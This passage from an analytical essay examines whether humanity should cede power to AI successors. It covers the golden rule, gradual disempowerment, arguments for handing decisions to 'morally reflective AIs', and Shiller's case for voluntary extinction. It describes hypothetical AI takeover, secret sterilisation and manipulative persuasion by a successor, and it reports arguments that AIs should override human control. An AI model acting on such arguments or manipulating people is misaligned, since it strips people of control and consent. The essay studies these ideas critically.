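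The failure does more to undermine any claim that humans have earned their place in charge. If a worthy ruler must respect weaker beings, humanity at present is not a very good one, and an AI that treated both people and chickens well would be a better one. A successor that followed this rule might well close the factory farms, and people who appeal to the rule could hardly object to it protecting other species.

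The standard may still be possible to meet. Some people already live by something close to it, and laws such as the German and French bans show that whole countries can move towards it. A secure successor would find it much easier to meet than humans do, since it would have far more resources and no inherited taste for meat.

### The golden rule

The golden rule, that you should treat others as you would want them to treat you, can seem to support giving power to AIs. Christiano finds the rule very compelling, even when others can do little for him in return. He wants to help people in extreme poverty and animals in factory farms largely because he would want their help if their situations were reversed. He feels much the same about aliens, and would be uncomfortable if the people of Earth exploited the people of Alpha Centauri.

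Christiano argues that if alignment is difficult, unaligned AIs may be in a similar position to aliens, with humans having all the power over them because humans got here first. By refusing to build any unaligned AI, people might run a significant risk of extinction, or of building an AI that nobody would be happy with. A "good cosmic citizen" might prefer to give control to an AI with utterly alien values. Christiano would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilizations as humanity, but there are almost certainly differences, and he finds the situation very confusing.

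Applying the golden rule means imagining yourself as each person your decision affects, so it doesn't require you to give any one of them whatever they want. Kant complained that a criminal could use the rule to argue with the judge who sentences him, since no judge would want to go to prison. But the judge also has to imagine being the criminal's next victim. Similarly, someone deciding whether to let an AI take over should imagine being the AI, and then being each of the people who would live under it. As the AI, they might ask not to be tortured, enslaved or deleted on a whim, and as one of the people, they would ask not to be killed. Humans can agree not to treat the AI in those ways and still insist on not being killed.

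After a handover, the AI has the power, and humans depend on it as it once depended on them. Under the golden rule, the AI should now treat people as it would have wanted them to treat it when it was weak. An AI that appealed to this rule to get a chance and then killed everyone would have broken it. So anyone who uses the rule to argue for handing over power has a reason to choose a successor that would follow it too. Christiano sets a version of this condition for his simulated civilizations, because he would release only those that would be generous to others in the same position.

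The rule works less well for minds that want very different things. One reader of Christiano's essay imagined AIs that reproduce by improving themselves and discarding their less fit versions. Such an AI might welcome its own replacement, and so feel entitled to replace less fit humans. The usual fix is to apply the rule more generally. The AI might not mind being discarded for a better version, but it would probably mind a stronger being overriding its wishes, and killing people who want to live overrides theirs.

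Another reader worried about counting the same intuition twice. Someone might help aliens out of concern for them, and also because a policy of helping strangers is beneficial if others adopt it. If both reasons come from the golden rule, adding them together could make that person too generous. Christiano replied that the intuition comes before any clear separation between values and strategy, and that learning that following it was good strategy would partly weaken it as evidence about what he values. This matters because a successor would often have no strategic reason to be generous to humans. The golden rule would restrain it only if it also cared about how things were for people in the weaker position.

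### Why succession appeals to people who build AI

Kulveit, who opposes successionism, tries to explain why it spreads, whether or not it is true. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet they are speeding it up, and they want to see themselves as good. They may also feel sad about becoming obsolete, dread extinction, and want to be on the winning side of history. Most of them grew up believing that technology generally makes life better. Believing that the successor will be wonderful, and that building it is heroic, relieves all of this discomfort.

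Kulveit thinks arguments for replacing humanity with AI combine older ideas. Contempt for "dumb apes" makes the loss of humanity seem less tragic. The comparison with children makes inheritance by AI seem natural. "Don't be speciesist" draws on the struggles against racism and on behalf of animals, which makes defending humanity look like bigotry. He adds that these arguments tend to leave out hard questions, such as who has the right to decide and whether the replacement should go ahead without most people's agreement.

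AIs may make the charge of prejudice more persuasive. Christiano expects developers to be able to make AIs that are very good at seeming to deserve sympathy, so that anyone who doubted a PepsiCo-like AI would look like a moral monster. Kulveit says that some ChatGPT personas have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. He warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. Christiano also sees the opposite risk, since humans can be terrible to creatures that do deserve sympathy.

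A commenter objected that it is bad form to psychologize opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he has similar concerns about the spread of ideas about AI doom. He believes successionism is false and dangerous, and lists some counterarguments in an appendix. But his account of why people find it attractive doesn't show that it is wrong, because a belief people want to hold may still be true.

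The account does affect how much weight the builders' agreement deserves. If they would find succession appealing whether or not it was good, the applause at Faggella's symposium is little evidence in its favour. The same caution applies to humanity's confidence that killing humans would be wrong, since the people who hold that view would prefer not to be killed. The general rule is less open to this suspicion than partiality, because it also requires humans to make sacrifices for chickens and perhaps for AIs.

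## Is it enough to be kept alive and comfortable without power?

A successor could follow a rule against killing weaker beings, leave people everything they need to live, and still give them no say in what happens to them. It could also end humanity without killing anyone, if people stopped having children. Everyone now alive might live long and comfortably in either case, so anyone who objects needs a reason other than death or hardship.

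### What sidelined people lose

People without power may lose control over their own lives, including where they live, how they spend their days and whether they have children. They also lose security, because a successor that can do as it likes may change its mind about them. And they lose influence over what becomes of the rest of the galaxy and whoever comes to live there.

Losing influence over the wider future matters less to most individuals than it sounds, because few people alive today have much of it. An equal share of humanity's influence would be one part in eight billion. Someone might go to work as usual after learning that AIs had taken over all decisions about other galaxies, but she would notice at once if an AI began deciding whom she could marry.

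Two imaginary arrangements show that people can suffer some of these losses without the others. In a well-kept reserve, the successor provides excellent food, medicine and entertainment, and protects people from each other, but it also decides how many people there will be, where they may go and which technologies they may use. On a self-governing Earth, people make their own laws. The successor controls everything beyond the Earth, but has guaranteed not to interfere with people there unless they try to build a rival AI.

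| | Well-kept reserve | Self-governing Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Control over their own lives | The successor decides, though it may consider people's wishes | People decide, except about building a rival |
| Security | Depends on the successor's goodwill | Depends on whether the guarantee holds |
| Influence over the wider future | None | None, unless the successor chooses to listen |

People in the reserve live much as young children do in a good home. Parents overrule their children for the children's own good, but unlike the keeper, they expect to stop. Many people want to make certain choices themselves, even if a superintelligent keeper would know better than they do what is good for them, as it surely would about diet or medicine. Someone who wants to choose her own husband doesn't get what she wants if the keeper assigns her an equally good one. The keeper could also be wrong, and people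 without power can't correct it.

Self-government avoids most of these problems, but it depends on the stronger party keeping its guarantee. In 1868, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux by treaty. Prospectors found gold there a few years later. Congress took the land in 1877, and the Sioux could not enforce the treaty.

Even a small annual risk adds up. If a successor had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of breaking its guarantee, someone with eighty years to live would have a 99% chance of never seeing it broken, but the guarantee would have only about a one-in-seven chance of lasting 20,000 years. A successor that supported people well could probably cure ageing, and then some people now alive would still be around when the guarantee failed. The guarantee would be safer if several independent AIs were ready to defend it against any one of them, or if the successor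 valued keeping its promises for its own sake, but people still couldn't enforce it themselves.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could end up in something like the reserve without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today largely because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to workers. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and she has the money because other people pay for her work. If AIs did all this work better and more cheaply, money would by default stop flowing to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

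People could lose power without any AI planning it. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to competitors that let AIs make decisions faster, and a country that did the same would fear falling behind its rivals.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to educate their citizens and grant them political rights. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. An economy run by AIs could put every government in that position. AI police and soldiers would also remove an older safeguard, since even a dictator now needs human troops, who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

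The comparison with oil states offers some hope, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to staff its offices and army, so its example doesn't show what would happen to a government that needed nobody.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways have more means of expression than ever but little influence over the states around them. They compare people under absolute disempowerment to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

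Relative disempowerment could feel like prosperity. Suppose people's incomes grow by 2% a year while the whole economy, which now mostly serves AIs, grows by 30%. After fifty years, people are 2.7 times richer, but their share of the economy is about 185,000 times smaller. They will stay comfortable only as long as they can afford land, energy and food, and AIs that can use these more profitably may bid up the prices. Relative disempowerment can therefore turn into absolute disempowerment without anyone deciding to harm people.

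According to Kulveit and colleagues, if governments taxed the AI economy to pay everyone an income, the problem would shift from the economy to the state. People would depend completely on a government that no longer depended on them, and the government would gain economic leverage over them. A guarantee to a self-governing Earth has the same weakness if people have nothing the guarantor needs.

How soon any of this might happen is uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If those scenarios are right, though, people may never have a moment when they can examine a successor and refuse it. They would have to judge many small transfers of power, each of which seemed sensible by itself.

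### The case for letting AIs decide

Some people would welcome a future in which humans have less power. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that in the best future, humans no longer make most high-stakes decisions. Its author, a blogger who wrote it as a visiting scholar at Forethought, wants those decisions to go to AIs that do careful moral philosophy and revise their values as they learn. Such AIs could be more virtuous than people, because developers can design them to be virtuous, while humans evolved through a process with no such goal. They could also be far more intelligent, and fast enough to deal with threats that develop more quickly than people can think.

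On this view, keeping people in charge with AIs as advisers would not be enough, because people would ignore advice they disliked, just as many who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. Letting humans veto the decisions of wiser AIs would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

Bentham's Bulldog also thinks the stakes are enormous. The best future would follow the correct moral values, if there are any. The blogger guesses that a future following a compromise among reasonable moral views would be worth less than a tenth as much, and that one nobody steered towards any moral aim would be worth less than a tenth of that, or under 1% of the best. The blogger expects the unsteered future if humans keep control. These estimates will seem too pessimistic to anyone who doesn't think it is a waste to leave a galaxy empty.

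The essay replies in several ways to the objection that this would disenfranchise humanity. Nearly all future minds may be digital, so keeping power in human hands could disenfranchise far more beings than handing it over. Bostrom has estimated that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, in which case billions of beings might benefit for every person who lost a say. Handing over power could also just mean giving AIs the vote, after which they would soon outnumber everyone else. Having a say may be valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions. For example, children can't vote, and few people think the public should decide which cancer treatments to develop.

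These replies are strong where a decision mostly affects others. Humans who governed a galaxy full of digital minds would be ruling others, and a claim to rule others is much weaker than a claim to run one's own life. But the number of minds in other galaxies doesn't justify letting an AI decide whom a person marries. The cancer example supports this distinction, because patients don't vote on which drugs to develop, but each can refuse a drug. The case for handing over decisions therefore justifies ending human control of the wider future much better than it justifies the reserve.

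Another worry is that nobody could undo the handover. Before handing over power, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog would look for strong evidence that the AIs are aligned, good at philosophy, coherent in what they want and unwilling to lock in their current values. They should also have made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company. If the handover came early, humans should be able to take power back through a legal process resembling a constitutional convention. The blogger asks why leaving humans in power, when they might later hand it to AIs, should be less risky than giving it to AIs who might later hand it back.

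The usual answer is that people who keep power for now can still give it up, while a superintelligent AI could keep it regardless of the law. But humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, even without obedient AIs to help them.

### Dividing up space

Bentham's Bulldog also proposed the deal described earlier, which would leave nearby space to current human values and let reflective AIs decide what to do with the rest. Both sides could get most of what they want, because common-sense morality mostly concerns what happens on and around Earth, while someone who wants to create as many happy minds as possible cares most about distant space, which contains nearly all the resources. Other galaxies would also take so long to reach that people who don't care much about the far future would give up little by letting others have them.

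One version discussed online would reserve everything within a billion light years for ordinary human values. That is about one part in 4,500 of the reachable universe, roughly twice the share that Shulman and Bostrom suggested leaving to humanity. If the reachable stars are evenly distributed and number 10²¹, Ord's lower estimate, this region would contain about 28 million stars for every person now alive.

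The deal works less well if either side cares what the other does with its share. Someone who thinks factory farming is horrific will still object to a galaxy full of it, even if another galaxy is full of vegans. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that most people might be horrified if the best use of space were to create an immense population with lives barely worth living. Humans might also mistreat digital minds in their own region. A stable deal would probably need a few rules that applied everywhere, such as a ban on torture, and someone with the power to enforce them on both sides.

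If the deal devoted the nearby region to people's present values instead of giving it to the people themselves, it would also lock those values in. Bentham's Bulldog finds this kind of lock-in frightening and compares it to the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on every later society.

The deal doesn't make the AIs trustworthy, either. People who don't care about distant galaxies give up little by letting AIs have them, but they risk everything nearby if the AIs turn out to be misaligned. So they would have good reason to demand much stronger evidence of alignment than someone who mainly hopes for a great future far away.

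### A wiser civilization, or stepping aside

Joe Carlsmith's version of the successor is a wiser civilization, which wouldn't require people to give up power. In Faggella's summary of their November 2025 interview, AIs are tools that help people think more clearly and do better philosophy. This partly answers the complaint that people would ignore good advice, because the aim is to improve people's thinking as well as the advice they get.

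Growing wiser might take a long time, but the delay would matter little on a cosmic scale. At Ord's rate of loss, a civilization that waited a thousand years before expanding would lose one part in five million of the reachable universe. Competition is the larger problem, because countries and companies that hand decisions to AIs may not wait for the others to become wise. Carlsmith's successor therefore probably requires agreements that slow the race.

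Martin Rees is more willing to see humans give up power. Faggella reports that Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that design their own successors, and thinks the real tragedy would be to waste the chance of a far more diverse future. Rees and a co-author write in Scientific American that a future of machines with no inner life would seem bleak, but if the machines are conscious, "we should surely welcome the prospect of their future hegemony".

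Consciousness is a sensible minimum requirement for anyone who wants the future to contain lives worth living, but Christiano's distinction between moral patients and good successors implies that it is no reason by itself to give a mind power. "Stepping aside" could also mean several things. People could keep governing themselves and let conscious AIs settle other galaxies. They would step aside much further if they accepted the reserve, and further still if they agreed to die out.

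### Shiller's case for dying out

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can create artificial beings with much better lives. His argument runs as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nobody could satisfy.
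3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that support humans would support better lives if they went to artificial beings.
5. So, once such beings are possible, humanity should leave its resources to them and let itself die out.

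Shiller assumes the first two premises and mostly defends the third, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Most people accept a similar principle about harm, which is why they prefer conserving the environment to exploiting it even when the choice changes who will exist. Shiller argues that no clear line separates making the future worse from failing to make it better. When different policies bring different people into existence, choosing the worse future doesn't lower any particular person's well-being, so the objection must be that it contains less well-being than the alternative, which is equally an objection to passing up a better future. He adds that almost every policy with long-term effects does some harm, so hardly any would be permissible if only harms counted.

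Shiller's proposal is milder than its conclusion sounds. He rules out coercion and asking anyone to commit suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have each other and their artificial descendants for company. If the population halved every generation, eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Shiller also accepts that a right to reproductive autonomy may permit people to have natural children. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing" to do but doesn't call it a duty.

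He considers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection give life depth. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections turned out to be good for them. The second is that humans could perfect themselves instead. He replies that starting afresh would probably be easier, and that human bodies would still need more resources. The third is that human diversity may be valuable. If it is, he would allow a "token number" of people to remain in small communities.

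The fourth premise is the most vulnerable. Shiller imagines humans and artificial beings competing for the Earth, where humans already use much of the land. The third premise requires that leaving the Earth to the artificial beings would *greatly* improve their prospects. It would hardly do so if they could spread through space, because they would have so much more already. On that scale, eight billion people could be the token number. A strict believer in the total view would answer that even a billionth of the universe could hold a vast number of good lives, but Shiller's principle is meant to persuade people who don't already hold that view.

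How much existing people would lose is also open to dispute. Many of them regard having children as one of the most important things in their lives, and many care about what will happen after they die. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial beings could supply a "collective afterlife", in which human-like lives continue after ours and make our own lives more meaningful. If so, the last humans would have less reason for despair. But this is a reason to create artificial offspring, which people could do while still having biological children.

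Shiller says that readers who find his conclusion unbelievable can treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He suggests that they might deny that people can create conscious machines, that people could ever know they had done so, or that people owe much to future generations. They could also accept all of that but hold that there is enough room for both humans and machines.

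### Childlessness, sterilization and persuasion

Suppose the human population falls to zero over several centuries and nobody dies early. Whether anyone has done wrong then depends largely on why people stopped having children.

If each of them freely decided against having children, they wronged nobody. Plenty of people make that choice now, and no one has a duty to become a parent so that the species can continue.

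If a successor secretly put something in the water to prevent births, it would wrong a great many people, even if they felt no pain and never found out. People now have about 130 million babies a year, and the successor would be making a decision that belongs to the parents. Someone who steals a letter offering a stranger a job wrongs the stranger, who may go through life thinking that nobody wanted to hire him. The secrecy would also prevent people from resisting. The successor would be overriding the wishes of the whole species for a tiny gain in resources, much as a murderous one would, and people would have similar reasons to distrust it.

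Other cases are less clear. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AIs can supply affection, patience and understanding that people often can't get from each other. Many people might come to prefer AI partners and have fewer children, without meaning to affect the future of the species. If the successor offered these companions because people wanted them, it might be no more to blame than the inventors of television. If it designed them to lower the birth rate and didn't say so, it would be doing the same thing as the poisoner of the water, only more slowly.

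The successor could also argue openly for extinction and persuade people to stop having children. It would be far more capable than anyone who heard it, so their choice might not be voluntary even if it looked that way. Kulveit and colleagues worry about systems of manipulation that can reliably override people's judgement. If the successor's argument did this, people would still feel that they had made up their own minds.

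### What valid consent would require

In medicine, a patient's agreement counts as consent only if she is competent to decide, understands what doctors propose, is free from undue pressure, and can refuse. Consent to extinction would have to meet at least that standard.

Understanding would be difficult because people would need to know whether the artificial beings were conscious and had good lives, and philosophers may still disagree about both. If nobody knew, an honest successor would have to say so. To be free from pressure, people who kept having children would need the same comfort and protection as everyone else. A successor that reserved its best medicine for the childless would be bribing some people to agree and coercing others.

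Persuasion is harder to judge, because it isn't wrong for a wiser being to change people's minds, as good teachers do. One useful test is whether the successor could have persuaded people of the opposite just as easily. Suppose human campaigners win a vote 60% of the time when their proposal is good and 20% of the time when it is bad. Winning then triples the odds that the proposal is good. If an AI would win 99% of the time whichever side it took, the result depends almost entirely on which side it chose, so its victory is no evidence of whether the proposal is good.

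People could ask other AIs, with different makers and aims, to examine the argument and present the other side, much as a patient who doubts her surgeon can ask another one. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a similar check before handing over power. The handover would go ahead only if leading AIs from rival companies agreed on the plan and investigators had checked for collusion. Asking other AIs would help less if they had all learned the same mistakes from similar training data, or if they all stood to gain.

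People also need time to withdraw their consent. If each generation were half the size of the last, almost eight million people would still be alive after ten generations, or about 300 years, and they could decide to increase the population again. If everyone stopped having children at once, after about fifty years hardly anyone would be young enough to reverse the decision, unless people had stored cells and the means to use them.

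### Can one generation consent for the species?

A generation doesn't need the species' permission to have fewer children, because a species isn't a person and can't give or refuse it. But a vote to stop everyone having children wouldn't bind the people who disagree, just as a vote to accept a murderous successor wouldn't. Young children, who can't vote, would have to live in the shrinking society their parents chose.

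If the minority is free to refuse, extinction becomes very unlikely. If only one person in a thousand wanted to continue the species, that would still be eight million people. If they doubled their numbers every generation, and their children felt the same way, there would be eight billion people again in about 300 years. A free humanity would therefore die out only if almost everyone agreed to it, in every culture and every generation.

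Humanity could fade away peacefully under a successor only if everyone agreed to it, and people have never agreed so completely about anything comparable. If it did happen, the unanimity would be a reason to suspect sterilization, pressure or manipulation. The need for unanimity is also a problem for Shiller, who wants humanity to arrange its own extinction but accepts that people may have a right to refuse. If even a small group refuses, the extinction won't happen.

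### What would be bad about a painless extinction?

Even if everyone consented, something might be lost. Andreas Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die even if humanity doesn't go extinct. The difference seems to be that others will survive them, and philosophers disagree about why that matters.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views on whether human extinction would be bad into three groups. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. Further-loss views add that the absence of humanity is a loss in itself, while pro-extinctionist views hold that this absence would be an improvement.

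Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a conclusion close to the equivalence view. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, make existing people suffer pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. Using contractualism, which judges actions by the objections individuals could reasonably raise to them, she finds that only the last two count. A voluntary extinction that caused neither would not be wrong on these grounds. But people whom a successor secretly sterilized could still object to what it did to them.

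In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Simon Beard and Kaczmarek challenge her assumption that people who never exist can have no claim to be born. But such a claim would also support creating happy artificial minds, so it may not favour humanity over a successor.

In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) contrasts the idea that people should maximize the number of happy lives with the idea that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that sustaining it is the right response to that value. On this second view, as on Cohen's, a better replacement would not fully make up for the loss of humanity. Frick also says that cherishing something doesn't commit anyone to making more of it. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns agrees that people can cherish the Great Sphinx without building another. But she notes that people die, so humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new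 trees replace the old ones. Frick's view would then give each generation a reason to have some children, though not necessarily very many.

That reason may weaken over time. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial, because they come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects the impartial reasons eventually to favour ending it, which could leave our descendants with a tragic conflict between the two. An artificial successor could cause that conflict sooner by offering something that seemed better from an impartial point of view.

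The answer also depends on what humanity is. Frick thinks it is special because of capacities such as complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons and the ability to make art. Finneron-Burns points out that if humanity consists of these capacities rather than a biological species, it could continue without humans. AIs that wrote poems, did science and cared about justice might then continue humanity, and a voluntary handover to them would not be an extinction.

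But the same idea counts against the reserve. Finneron-Burns imagines people becoming so dependent on technology that they lose their intelligence, and she suspects many of us would say that humans had survived but humanity had not. A successor that did all the thinking, discovering and deciding could have a similar effect on people, even if they were healthy and content. If humanity matters because of what people can do, a successor has to leave them something to do that depends on them.
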